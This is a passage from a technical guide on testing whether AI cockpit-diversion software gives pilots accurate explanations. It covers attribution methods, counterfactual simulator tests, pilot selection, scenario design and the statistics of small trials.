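When a system has no rules or tree to read, engineers can try feature attribution, which divides its output among its inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from the branch of game theory that studies how partners should divide what they earn together. The share of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

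Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ factors, $S$ is any group of them without $i$, $|S|$ is the number of factors in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the factors in $S$ are present. The formula gives the average rise in output when factor $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the factors one at a time.

An aircraft with two healthy engines might be short of fuel and heading for an airport with a strong crosswind. Its software might score the risk of continuing at 10 with neither problem, 30 with low fuel alone, 40 with the crosswind alone and 80 with both (these figures are also invented). Low fuel adds 20 points if it comes first, raising the score from 10 to 30, and 40 points if it comes second, raising it from 40 to 80. The Shapley value of low fuel is the average of the two, 30 points. The crosswind adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its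 Shapley value is 40. The two values add up to 70 points, the whole rise from 10 to 80.

If a display showed these shares as two bars, a pilot would probably conclude that the crosswind was the main reason for diverting. Whether she is right depends on the score at which the software diverts, which the shares don't show.

| Software diverts at | Crosswind alone (40) | Low fuel alone (30) | What would cancel the diversion |
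|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Continues | Continues | Removing either problem |
| 35 or more | Diverts | Continues | Removing the crosswind |
| 25 or more | Diverts | Diverts | Removing both problems |

With both problems the score is 80, so the aircraft diverts in every row and the bars look the same. The pilot can't use subtraction to work out whether it would still divert without the fuel problem either. Taking fuel's 30 points from 80 leaves 50, but the real score without the fuel problem is 40, because some of those 30 points came from the two problems making each other worse. If the software diverted at 45, she would expect the aircraft to keep diverting once the fuel problem had gone, but it would continue to the destination.

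None of this makes Shapley values wrong, but they only divide up a score, and a pilot wants to know what would have to change.

The shares also depend on what it means for a factor to be absent. "No low fuel" could mean full tanks or the average fuel on a typical flight. The engineers have to record which meaning they used.

### Rebuilding the system from its explanation

If an attribution accurately describes how a controller works, engineers should be able to build a working copy from it. de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a flight controller that learned to fly a simulated Cessna Citation business jet.

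The researchers used SHAP, a method of approximating Shapley values, to work out how much each measurement contributed to the movement of the control surfaces. The contributions were almost linear, and many made aeronautical sense. For example, when the nose was rising faster, the controller applied more elevator to push it down. Other contributions looked destabilising, but the researchers could suggest reasons for those too. An expert asked only whether the explanation was plausible might well have accepted it at this point.

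The researchers then fitted lines to the contributions, built a simple controller from those lines, and gave it the aircraft's recorded states. Its commands closely matched the original controller's in a rolling manoeuvre, but not in two pitching manoeuvres near the stall, where the wing begins to lose lift. In one of the pitching manoeuvres, the simple controller entirely failed to reproduce a second rhythm in the elevator's movement.

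The SHAP analysis treated the neural network as fixed, but the controller kept learning as it flew. Its weights changed by less than 10% of the largest weight during the period, but this was enough to make the explanation inaccurate. When the researchers split the flight into shorter segments and explained each one separately, the explanations matched the controller's behavior more closely.

Researchers often express this kind of agreement as a score called fidelity. *xSRL* (2024), a paper on explaining software agents with added safety controls, measured how often explanations matched an agent's choice between its policies, the learned strategies it can switch between. For one agent, they matched 59.2% of the time, which was relatively high in that comparison. Because most of a flight is routine, explanations could match the software 99% of the time overall and still be wrong whenever an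 engine fails. Engineers should therefore report fidelity separately for the emergencies in which pilots will rely on the explanations.

### Comparisons with alternatives

A comparison directly answers the pilot's question, "Why not the nearer airport?" The display might show a 95% chance of a safe landing at the farther airport and 60% at the nearer one.

*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports comparisons like this for a fighter in a simple two-dimensional simulation. The fighter had six possible actions and completed its task in 825 of 1,000 test runs. The researchers compared the average reward for its chosen action with the average reward for the others. When it chose to shoot, for instance, shooting earned more than any alternative would have.

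That is good evidence that shooting was a sensible choice, but not of how the neural network made it. The network may have reacted to something that usually accompanies a good shot, just as the cargo aircraft's software might favour maintenance bases that happen to have long runways. Kar and colleagues didn't test for this. Averages over 1,000 runs are also weak evidence about any single run, such as the flight a pilot is on.

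When an explanation compares options, engineers can check it by looking for cases where the comparison doesn't match what the software did. If the nearer airport has the better figures and the aircraft still turns toward the farther one, the figures did not determine the choice.

### Text from a language model

A language model can turn any of this material into fluent sentences. It can also write a fluent reason without any such material, because it produces likely text, and nothing in that process ties the reason to the calculation that chose the airport.

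*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test such text. A language model describes how a learned system behaves, and the method converts the description into explicit rules that can be run and scored. The rules performed satisfactorily on certain tasks. This is the same idea as rebuilding the flight controller, and it would suit a diversion system. If the text claims that the software avoids wet runways under 1,900 metres, engineers can write that as a rule and count how often the rule picks the same airport as the software.

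The best-known cautionary example from a cockpit involves false advice rather than a false account of the system's own reasons. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 23 pilots in a simulated Beech G36, a single-engined light aircraft, at a hot mountain airport. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model with access to the aircraft's manuals. The other had LISA, a tool that monitored the flight data and gave short warnings based on past accidents.

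In the first scenario, the engine was producing too little power, and the right decision was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario, the engine was working normally, but the aircraft was heavy and the air was thin. All those with LISA climbed to safety, compared with 36% of those with the language model.

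Nine of the 11 pilots in the language model group ignored the model in the second scenario. The other two asked it about flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing. The manual called for flaps up in those conditions. The model wrongly recommended extending them slightly, which helps in most training aircraft, and both pilots crashed. Arnold and colleagues reported that the answer had confirmed a mistake most of the pilots were already inclined to make.

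Two crashes are too few to show how often this would happen. By the reported percentages, about five of the nine pilots who ignored the model also crashed, so the flap advice may not have caused the two crashes. LISA also had live flight data and spoke without being prompted, which makes the comparison a poor test of language models themselves. The flap answer is still a useful example for testers because it was wrong but sounded right to qualified pilots.

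Models newer than Claude 3 Opus make similar mistakes. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, completed the whole procedure safely in 72.6% of its runs. In failed runs from four of the models, the researchers found recurring reasons that were plausible as general aviation knowledge but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. These models had no handbook to consult, so the test was harder than a real installation should be, but the model in the flap incident did have the manual. Since different models gave the same bad reasons, asking one language model to check another's explanation is a weak safeguard.

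### Changing the situation and running it again

The most direct test of a stated reason is to remove it and see whether the decision changes. In 1994, Johnson's simulated fighter pilot tested its own decisions this way, using a program called Debrief. When asked why the pilot had started using its weapons, Debrief recalled the situation and replayed the decision to check that it came out the same. It then removed one fact at a time, and any fact whose removal changed the decision had mattered. Seven replays were enough to explain that decision.

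Suppose the display gives low fuel as the reason for diverting the aircraft. The engineers load the recorded situation into a simulator and confirm that the software diverts again. Then they raise the fuel to a normal amount and leave the crosswind unchanged. The risk score falls to 40. If the software diverts at 50 or more, the aircraft now continues, which shows that the low fuel affected the decision to divert.

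If the aircraft diverts at a score of 25 or more, it still diverts without the low fuel, but this doesn't show that the message was false. When the engineers restore the low fuel and remove the crosswind, the score is 30 and the aircraft also diverts. It continues only when both problems are gone. Either problem would have been enough to cause the diversion, so removing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. The same problem would have affected Debrief's procedure.

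The message is still poor because a pilot who found that the fuel gauge was faulty and the tanks were nearly full would expect the aircraft to continue, when it would still divert because of the crosswind. If the message were "Low fuel or the crosswind alone would require a diversion", she would expect the diversion.

These four runs also can't show how the software reached its decision. It might add up a score, in which case both problems contributed. Or it might check the crosswind first and stop as soon as it finds a reason to divert, in which case it never checked the fuel and the message is false after all. Both designs produce the same four results, so the engineers need the software's internal log or a way to change its intermediate steps to tell them apart.

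If adding fuel changes the choice of airport, the reason might be the weight, because more fuel makes the aircraft heavier and a heavier aircraft needs a longer runway. The engineers can hold the weight constant in the simulator, but that gives the software a combination of fuel and weight that could never occur in flight, and it may respond oddly. It makes sense to run the case both ways and investigate if the results differ.

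Some systems also behave differently from run to run on the same case. In the cockpit tests by Yuan and colleagues, the best model succeeded on all three attempts at only 53.4% of the tasks, well below its overall success rate. If such a system changes its decision once after the engineers add fuel, the change might be due to chance. The engineers should run the original case perhaps 20 times, then run the altered case as many times and compare how often the system makes each decision.

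Simulators also allow finer tests. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026), a paper on software that controls the airflow around fast aircraft, proposes masking individual sensors or delaying the controls and watching how the software and the airflow respond.

In the engine-failure case, the message "Needs 1,900 metres on one engine in the wet, has 1,600" gives the engineers a number to test. They can set the nearer runway's length to 1,850 metres and then to 1,950. If the software switches to the nearer airport between those lengths, the figure is right. If it switches at 1,700, runway length matters but the message gives the wrong requirement. They should also change things the message doesn't mention. If moving the maintenance base changes the diversion, the message has left out a cause.

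The acceptance criterion, again with invented numbers, might read: "In at least 195 of 200 simulated diversions where the message names runway length as the only obstacle, making the runway long enough changes the aircraft's choice. Engineers account for every exception."

### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

This testing would be less necessary if the software were readable. Bewley and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges researchers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so there is no separate program that could produce a better-sounding reason than the real one. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* adds that explaining a system afterwards doesn't change it, whereas an interpretable design can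 force it to rely on physical features likely to hold in new conditions.

For diversions, the evidence is mixed on the common objection that readable models perform worse. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compared three models on 7,140 choices of airport, which the researchers generated from a survey of professional pilots. A neural network agreed with the expected choice 82.20% of the time, compared with 86.34% for one rule-based model and 78.33% for another.

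The most accurate model was a set of rules, but it was harder to read than the less accurate set, which gave each factor its own range, as in "runway over 2,000 metres and crosswind under 20 knots". The more accurate set used curved boundaries that combined all the factors. An engineer could inspect such a rule, but a pilot could hardly follow it during an emergency. The study measured agreement with labels derived from the survey, so a high score doesn't mean that the diversions were safe.

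Making the control system itself readable can have greater drawbacks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses the effects of converting a neural network into a decision tree. The network can adjust a control smoothly, while the tree jumps from one setting to another at each threshold. Rapid switching can wear out the machinery, and engineers have to show that the aircraft stays stable despite it.

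This objection is weak when the software is choosing an airport. A diversion is a choice among a few options and depends on quantities that pilots have names for. The software also has seconds to decide, whereas the controller in the simulated Citation issued a new command 50 times a second. A team building a diversion system should therefore start with a readable model and accept a complex one only if it chooses clearly better airports in realistic tests. For the software that moves the elevator, an explanation added afterwards may be the only practical kind, but a pilot in an emergency is unlikely to need it.

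Even a diversion system with readable rules may get some of its facts from a neural network. If a camera system classifies the nearer runway as wet, the rules will show exactly how that led to the choice of the farther airport, but not why the runway was classified as wet. The camera system may have misclassified fresh tarmac. The engineers would have to test the camera system separately, on the same runway when it is dry, wet and newly resurfaced.

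## Choosing the testers, scenarios and flights

Once engineers have good evidence that the message about the short runway states the software's real reason, the team can show it to pilots. But if those pilots helped write the message, or the software is right in every case they fly, the team will learn very little from the results, however good they look.

### Selecting and briefing pilots

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a US review committee recommended that tests involve trained pilots who represent an aircraft's eventual users. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), suggests how to choose them. The guidance is voluntary and deals with cockpit systems in general, which include diversion messages as well as warning lights.

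Developmental test pilots work for the manufacturer and join a project early. They are trained to spot assumptions about users in a design. One of them might notice that "needs 1,900 metres" only makes sense to a pilot who knows that the figure allows for the failed engine. They also help engineers write the scenarios, which disqualifies them from flying them as participants. GAMA says the same of any developmental test pilot who worked on the design or the test plan.

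Operational pilots, GAMA's term for line pilots, are the closest match to the eventual users. A cargo pilot might point out that her company expects a call to its operations desk before any diversion, which would take one of her three minutes. GAMA warns against using these pilots too heavily in simulators. Repeated emergencies can tire them, shake their confidence, or teach them a response that is wrong for the aircraft they normally fly. If a pilot has spent a day catching false runway lengths, the team should tell her before she leaves which faults were invented.

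Authority pilots work for the regulator or hold powers delegated by it. They judge whether the scenarios and the group of pilots are adequate, approve the test data, and decide whether the system complies with the rules. They don't normally supply data during development, but GAMA strongly recommends involving them then. If an authority pilot thinks the outdated-runway case is too easy, the team can find out while changing it still takes only an afternoon.

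GAMA's example order of preference for participants puts developmental test pilots first and operational pilots last during development, then reverses for certification testing. GAMA allows moving operational pilots up the order when the aim is to check early assumptions about users. That exception fits explanations well, because how a message should be worded depends on what its reader already knows.

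The group should include captains and first officers, with some pilots close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000. When two pilots fly together, GAMA prefers both to come from the same airline, so that differences in company procedure don't get mixed up with the effects of the design. For a test of wording, it is worth including pilots from two or three language backgrounds. Pilots' height matters when testing whether they can reach a switch, but a team testing a line of text can ignore it.

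Every participant should also be naive, meaning that they had no part in developing the system and haven't seen the test plan. The briefing should train pilots well enough that nobody can blame a misreading on lack of training, but GAMA notes that dwelling on one failure will lead them to expect it. For the diversion message, the team could explain each figure, let the pilots practise two ordinary diversions, and show them the rating scales. On outdated runway data, the briefing should include only the one sentence that will appear in the manual.

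In the simulator experiment by Arnold and colleagues, a language model gave bad advice about flaps. Sensibly, both groups were told that they would be evaluating some form of automated assistance, so the comparison group didn't know its role. But the volunteers also knew that the scenarios came from real accidents, and after the first one the staff told them that the engine had been failing and that they should have stayed on the ground. A pilot who has been told this will be on guard in the next scenario. That matters more when testing whether she notices a bad diversion unprompted than when testing whether she can climb out of a hot mountain airport.

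When an aircraft has two pilots, the team can give one of them a script. GAMA calls this person a confederate. A confederate captain could be busy with the engine in every run and leave the message to the other pilot, so that all participants deal with the message under similar conditions. In certification testing, the authority has to approve the use of a confederate.

### Writing the test points

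A test point for the failing engine might read:

> The aircraft is flying at night, 12 miles from the nearer airport, when the left engine begins to fail. The message appears, and five seconds later the aircraft starts its turn. The pilot runs the checklist, talks to the controller and accepts or rejects the diversion. The controller gives the runway length only if the pilot asks. The test team records when the pilot first looks at the message, what she decides, when, and why. The scenario ends at landing or after 12 minutes.

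The controller gets this instruction because, if he helps one pilot by mentioning the new runway length and doesn't tell another, their results aren't comparable.

Five test points cover the main combinations of advice and explanation. As before, the figures are invented.

| Test point | Situation | Message | Sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice, good explanation | The nearer runway is wet and 1,600 metres long | "Needs 1,900 metres on one engine in the wet, has 1,600" | Accept, and name the runway length as the reason |
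| Sound advice, poor explanation | The same | "Diverting to optimal airport" | Accept, after finding the runway figures elsewhere |
| Unsound advice, persuasive explanation | Builders have lengthened the nearer runway to 2,100 metres, but the database still holds 1,600 | "Needs 1,900 metres on one engine in the wet, has 1,600" | Check the length, then reject |
| Missing data | The nearer airport has sent no report on its runway surface | "Surface unknown, assumed wet. Needs 1,900 metres wet, 1,500 dry, has 1,600" | Ask the controller, then decide |
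| High workload | The first or third situation, with a second warning and frequent radio calls | As in that situation | As in that situation |

If pilots accept the sound diversion just as quickly with the poor message as with the good one, they are probably trusting the software rather than reading the message. If some of them reject it when they see the poor message, they will try to land on a runway 300 metres too short. That would be good evidence that the longer message is worth the screen space.

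The unsound case needs a clue that an attentive pilot could find. Here, the papers she reads before the flight could include a notice that the longer runway has opened, and the controller knows the length. Without such a clue, every pilot would fail and the team would learn nothing about the message. In Arnold and colleagues' study, the clue was the failing engine's speed on take-off, which was 2,500 revolutions per minute when a healthy engine would have reached at least 2,650.

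This case can also expose a weak criterion. Under one criterion suggested earlier, the message shows the date of the runway data only when they are more than six months old. If the builders finished last month and the database is two months old, the message shows no date. If most pilots accept the diversion in this case, the team might decide that six months is too long, or that the date should always appear.

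The missing-data case needs two versions. In one, the controller reports a dry runway, so 1,600 metres is enough and the pilot should turn back. In the other, the controller reports a wet runway and the pilot should continue. With only one version, a pilot who always turned back, or never did, might pass without understanding the message.

The effect of workload is harder to test, because a pilot who has discovered that a runway was longer than the message claimed will look for the same kind of error again. If she flew the unsound case a second time with a higher workload, the comparison would mix the effect of workload with what she had learned. The team could give half of the pilots the quiet version and the other half the busy one. It could also build a second unsound case around a different airport and a different error, such as reporting a runway as closed when it has reopened after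 repairs.

Pilots also become suspicious when too much of the advice is bad. The set therefore needs ordinary diversions between the awkward ones, including the earlier case where the software rightly picks the nearer airport because of a crosswind. One unsound diversion in ten would be more realistic than one in three, though still far more than anyone would tolerate in service. But at 20 minutes each, ten runs take over three hours, and the later results may reflect the pilots' fatigue. Six or seven runs is probably a workable compromise.

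Pilots should fly the runs in different orders, and their assignment to conditions should vary too. In *Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing*, Monk, Fettrow and colleagues (2024) report a test of collision-avoidance automation on a NASA research flight with two helicopters. Only one of the research pilots wore the eye tracker, and that pilot flew almost none of the runs in which a human made the avoiding turn. So the researchers couldn't compare where pilots looked under manual and automatic control, and they recommended a more structured assignment for the next trial.

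Someone who didn't write the test points should check them for flaws. When Yuan and colleagues built their emergency tasks for language models, they had a separate model help search for tasks that gave away information, that nobody could complete, or that an agent could pass through a loophole in the scoring. A trial with pilots can have the same flaws. For example, a pilot who saw a test card headed "Outdated runway" on the engineer's knee would know what the problem was.

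### From the desk to the simulator

The cheapest stage is a desk review, in which a few pilots read the messages beside a map and a weather report and say what they would do. Ho and colleagues' slide experiment was a more formal version of this. Teams can find bad wording within a day this way, but they learn little about timing, because a pilot at a desk has nothing else to do. At the same stage, teams can run software-only trials, as Yuan and colleagues did with language models in a simulated cockpit, to find out which emergencies produce bad messages before any pilot encounters them.

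In the simulator, the team can start with only the diversion display and a clock, then add the checklist, the radio and the rest of the flight. GAMA calls the simplest sessions "part-task" and the most complete ones "full-mission". It also distinguishes evaluations from tests. An evaluation can use an unfinished interface, and the authority is generally absent. A test needs hardware and software that conform to the final design, but it can still take place in a simulator.

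In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator. The model received live flight data and weather, looked up information in the aircraft's manuals, and gave recommendations on an ordinary screen or in virtual reality. The European project JARVIS tested its digital assistant for pilots in three phases of a simulated flight. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, studied their workload and awareness of the situation, and asked about trust afterwards. Eye tracking would be very useful for the diversion message, because it could separate pilots who read the runway figures and misjudged them from pilots who never looked.

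Unsound advice belongs mainly in the simulator, because a pilot who believes it may crash, as both pilots who took the flap advice did. Also, on a real aircraft a safety pilot would take over before the mistake became dangerous, so the team would never learn whether the test pilot would have caught it herself a minute later.

Flight safety also limits how much a test can rely on surprise, because the person responsible for an aircraft has to know what the test involves. Someone who knows that the next message is false can't show whether it would have fooled her. In the NASA helicopter trial, Monk and colleagues briefed the research pilots for safety on what to expect in every encounter. That was clearly right for two aircraft on converging paths, but a similar briefing would make the outdated-runway test pointless.

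A mild version could still be tested in flight. If both engines work, one is throttled back to imitate the failure, and the aircraft has plenty of fuel, flying to the wrong airport would only waste time. The safety pilot, but not the participant, would know that the runway length was false. This test would be sensible only after the same case has produced no surprises in the simulator, and only to learn whether vibration, glare and real radio traffic change how pilots read the message.

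A diversion message that depends on small text or a precise touch could pass every simulator run and then fail in rough air. In the NASA trial, pilots answered a short questionnaire on a tablet by dragging sliders with a finger, and the helicopter's vibration made this difficult. The eye-tracking data were also worse in flight than in the simulator.

### Safety limits in flight

Pipistrel, a maker of light aircraft, developed its automatic landing system on an optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot on board. In a talk for the Flight Test Safety Committee, Pipistrel's head of flight test and a flight-control engineer from a partner company described how they built up to the first automatic landing. They began with the actuators and sensors, moved on to simple autopilot functions, and tested automatic taxiing and braking before automatic take-off. They rehearsed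 the whole landing manoeuvre at a safe height, then flew real approaches and broke them off lower and lower until they were confident enough to let the aircraft touch down. By the time of the talk, it had made 65 automatic landings.

The rehearsal at altitude couldn't reproduce ground effect, the change in airflow close to a runway. But it showed that the system wasn't behaving erratically, which the team needed to know before flying lower.

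The pilot could press a button to disconnect the system within about a tenth of a second, and would then be flying an ordinary light aircraft. If the button failed, the pilot could use a separate hardware switch, then a switch that cut the power. The pilot could also overpower the actuators, and the aircraft carried a parachute. The team checked these mechanisms before every flight. At first it also restricted how far the system could move the control surfaces, avoided gusts and turbulence, and used the longest and widest runway in Slovenia. Even with these precautions, the team rated the remaining risk as medium.

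The crew consisted of a test pilot and an expert on the system. Sending the expert put another person at risk, but the team judged it safer than sending the pilot alone because one person would have had too much to monitor. An explanation trial requires even more monitoring. The participant reads the message while the safety pilot watches the aircraft, and a third person may be needed to run the scenario, either on board or by data link.

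For the cargo aircraft, a similar build-up might start at 8,000 feet with the message on the display and the automatic turn switched off. The next flights would let the aircraft turn, and later ones would let it begin an approach and break it off at a fixed height. The team should write down the lowest height, the worst weather and the least fuel it will accept. The team also needs a phrase that means "this fault is real", because a crew pretending that one engine has failed could easily mistake a real warning for part of the test.

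Testers follow the same practices with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to fly experimental software. The Air Current reports that artificial intelligence first controlled the jet in late 2022, under tightly constrained conditions. In 2025 students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train software to dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, they wanted to find out whether skills learned in simplified, randomised simulations would carry over to live flight. The team also used a high-fidelity F-16 simulator, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Only the best versions of the software flew. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes pilots handing over control with a tablet and standing by to take it back.

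DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that in April 2026 the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of a live aircraft in eight flights. A parallel project tested rules intended to stop the software from exceeding limits set by its operator. An Air Force release, EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says that the combined team finished all its ground testing within three months. The X-62A is a good model for letting software fly an aircraft safely, but none of these accounts mentions a test of explanations, and the trials don't show whether the pilot on board could have understood why the jet turned.

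### What the trials in aircraft tested

Other recent flights put pilots and assistants together. They tested assistance, workload or trust, and none of them compared one explanation with another.

The largest test by number of pilots took place in a Learjet 25. Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes an iPad assistant that searches manuals and checklists and returns guidance within seconds. Twenty-four pilots from the Test Pilot School flew two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing system failures. FlightGlobal reports that they reserved rare and cascading failures for a simulator at Stanford because they considered them too dangerous to attempt in flight.

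Having each pilot fly under both conditions is efficient because it compares pilots with themselves. It works best when half start with the assistant, because otherwise practice on the first flight could be mistaken for a benefit of the assistant on the second. But the study compared flying with the assistant to flying without it, so if pilots diagnosed failures faster, they might have benefited from its reasons or simply from not having to turn pages. Testing the explanations would mean giving pilots the assistant on both flights and removing its reasons on one.

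One student on the test team said the flights helped him understand "what information they trusted, and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure." Those questions would be very useful for writing explanations. The researchers were still analysing the data when Beach wrote, and no results appear to have been published by late 2026.

The European project DARWIN tested a digital co-pilot in May 2025 with four test pilots on four flights in a Pipistrel Panthera, a four-seat light aircraft. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes pilots acting out drowsiness, incapacitation and a passenger's illness. The system gave several levels of alert and took over tasks when the pilot seemed drowsy, and it started an emergency landing when the pilot was incapacitated. When the passenger fell ill, it could suggest a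 diversion or contact air traffic control.

That diversion would have been a natural place to test an explanation, but DLR describes the trial as a test of robustness and of how easy the interface was to use. It calls the flights successful but gives no measurements of the pilots' performance. The flights are useful evidence that a team can stage these emergencies in a real aircraft, but they can't show whether a pilot would have spotted a bad suggestion.

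Operational crews have begun to fly with assistants too. Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that the start-up Beacon AI flew its assistant, Murdock, on three KC-46A tankers in August and September 2026, over five flights totalling 20 hours. Murdock gives the crew information and can't control the aircraft. The account comes from the company, which was testing the assistance and didn't report any measure of how well crews understood it.

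Only one of these campaigns both used an aircraft that flew itself most of the time and led to published findings about the people on board. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The aircraft, a two-seat Quad City Challenger 2 with software from the Canadian company Ribbit, could taxi, take off, cruise and land on its own. The team flew every test in simulation first.

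The three engineers and two test pilots who had conducted the flights later watched synchronised cockpit video and graphs and rated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, from 0 to 1. They also estimated the trust threshold below which they would have taken over. Both trust and the threshold changed with the phase of flight. The threshold was low while taxiing and highest during landing. During take-off and landing, the pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch.

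According to the findings, pilots sometimes took over while taxiing because the software braked and accelerated too gently for their taste, even though the engineers could see that it was working as intended. Counting every takeover as a rejection of the system's reasons would therefore be a mistake. Pilots also became more stressed when the nose dropped suddenly just after take-off, even when this was safe. A short explanation might help, but it would have to come before the movement, when the pilot is busiest.

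The ratings are weak evidence. The five people knew how each flight ended, were rating a system they worked on, and inferred their past trust partly from their own body language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the flights were not designed to study trust. The study also covered normal operations and did not vary any explanation, so it can't show whether an explanation would have raised or lowered trust, or whether the trust was appropriate.

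Pilots in the NASA helicopter trial gave their ratings straight after each encounter. They found the ride rougher when the automation avoided the other aircraft without asking (5.8 on a scale from 1 to 10) than when they flew the manoeuvre themselves (4.0). Monk and colleagues suspected that larger speed changes and unpredictability caused this. An explanation could reduce only the unpredictability, and the trial didn't test one.

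### What a small trial can support

Suppose that the team runs the outdated-runway case and no pilot accepts the bad diversion. The result is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the number of pilots. If the true rate of unsafe acceptance is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

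$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is about 53% with four trials, 12% with 24 and 5% with 59. If half of all pilots would accept the bad diversion, a test with four pilots would still have a one in 16 chance of recording no acceptances. Four pilots took part in the DARWIN flights and 24 in the Learjet tests, although neither study counted unsafe acceptances. A team that wanted to rule out a rate above 1% would need 299 trials with no unsafe acceptances.

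GAMA's guidance for certification testing recommends three to five crews, and more where a design is especially new or complex. The purpose is mainly to find problems, and five crews are enough to find common ones. If a message confuses half of all crews, a test with five will reveal the problem 97% of the time. If it confuses one crew in ten, the test will reveal it only 41% of the time. Five crews are far too few to show that a rare problem is absent. Even if the message confuses none of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all crews it would confuse is 45%.

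Flying the same pilots more often doesn't solve this. If a pilot tends to trust whatever a display tells her, she will bring that habit to every run, and she also remembers the previous ones. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a set of repeated ones is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per pilot and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials by the same pilot. Twelve pilots who fly five unsound cases each produce 60 trials. If $\rho$ is 0.5, these are worth 20 independent ones, and the bound rises from 5% to about 14%.

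Monk and colleagues obtained 64 runs from two research pilots. An explanation trial with the same 32 runs per pilot and the same correlation would give about as much information as four independent trials. The correlation is also impossible to estimate when nobody makes a mistake, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to count pilots instead of runs, and to use only each pilot's first unsound case.

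The formula also assumes that the participants resemble the pilots who will use the system. Arnold and colleagues recruited 23 volunteers from an estimated 7,000 pilots in their area. The volunteers' average age was about 50, compared with about 43 for all US pilots, and private pilots were over-represented. A bound calculated from this group applies only to similar pilots in the same scenario, and a larger group recruited the same way would have the same bias.

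The earlier criterion requires comparing pilots who see the explanation with pilots who see only the diversion, which takes even more people. If the explanation raised unsafe acceptance from 20% to 50%, a dangerous increase, a conventional test would need about 40 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With eight in each group, as in Zhang and colleagues' diversion study, the team would probably miss the increase and might report that the explanation did no harm.

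Few teams can put 80 line pilots through a full-mission simulator, but they may be able to get each pilot for an hour at a desktop simulator, to fly two ordinary diversions and then the outdated-runway case. Arnold and colleagues used Microsoft Flight Simulator and controls that anyone can buy. The desktop trial would give a usable estimate of how often pilots believe a false message, though in a quiet room with nothing at stake. The team could then use its expensive full-mission simulator hours to test whether a few crews have time to read the message while also dealing with the checklist, the radio and the second warning.

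## Scoring understanding and deciding pass or fail

Suppose the team has run that desktop trial with 80 line pilots. Half saw the message about the short runway, and the other half saw only the name of the farther airport. Each pilot flew two ordinary diversions and then the one with the outdated runway length. The team now has 240 decisions, with recordings, times and questionnaires, and must decide whether the message passes.

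The results may well conflict. A pilot may like a message that she has misunderstood, or understand a message perfectly and still accept a bad diversion because she has no time to check the facts. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to test explanations, therefore separates measures of users' satisfaction, their trust, the joint performance of person and machine, and users' mental models, which are their working ideas of how a system behaves.

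The table shows how the team might take the most common measures in the engine-failure case.

| Measure | Sample item | When to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "The message told me what I needed to know." (Agree or disagree, 1 to 5) | After the run |
| Trust | "I would accept this system's next diversion without checking it." (1 to 5) | Before the first run and after each one |
| Workload | "How hurried were you between the engine failure and your decision?" (1 to 10) | After the run, or in flight once the aircraft is level and the cockpit is quiet |
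| Prediction | "If the nearer runway were 2,000 metres long, where would the aircraft go?" | After the decision, with the simulator paused, or after landing |
| Situation awareness | "How far away is the nearer airport now?" | With the simulator paused, or over the radio in flight |
| Response time | Seconds from the start of the turn to the pilot's decision | Throughout the run, from the recording |
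| Reliance | Whether the pilot accepted the diversion, and whether it was sound | At every diversion |

### Questionnaires

Pilots can judge whether a message was easy to read, useful and free of clutter. Hoffman (2019), in slides on explainable AI, lists such judgements under satisfaction and lists fidelity and completeness separately, as qualities of the explanation itself. A pilot who rates the runway message five out of five for completeness can't know whether it left out the maintenance base.

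Some people tend to agree with any statement on a form, so some items should be worded negatively, such as "I had to guess why the aircraft turned." If a pilot agrees with both that statement and "The reason was clear", the team should ask her what she meant.

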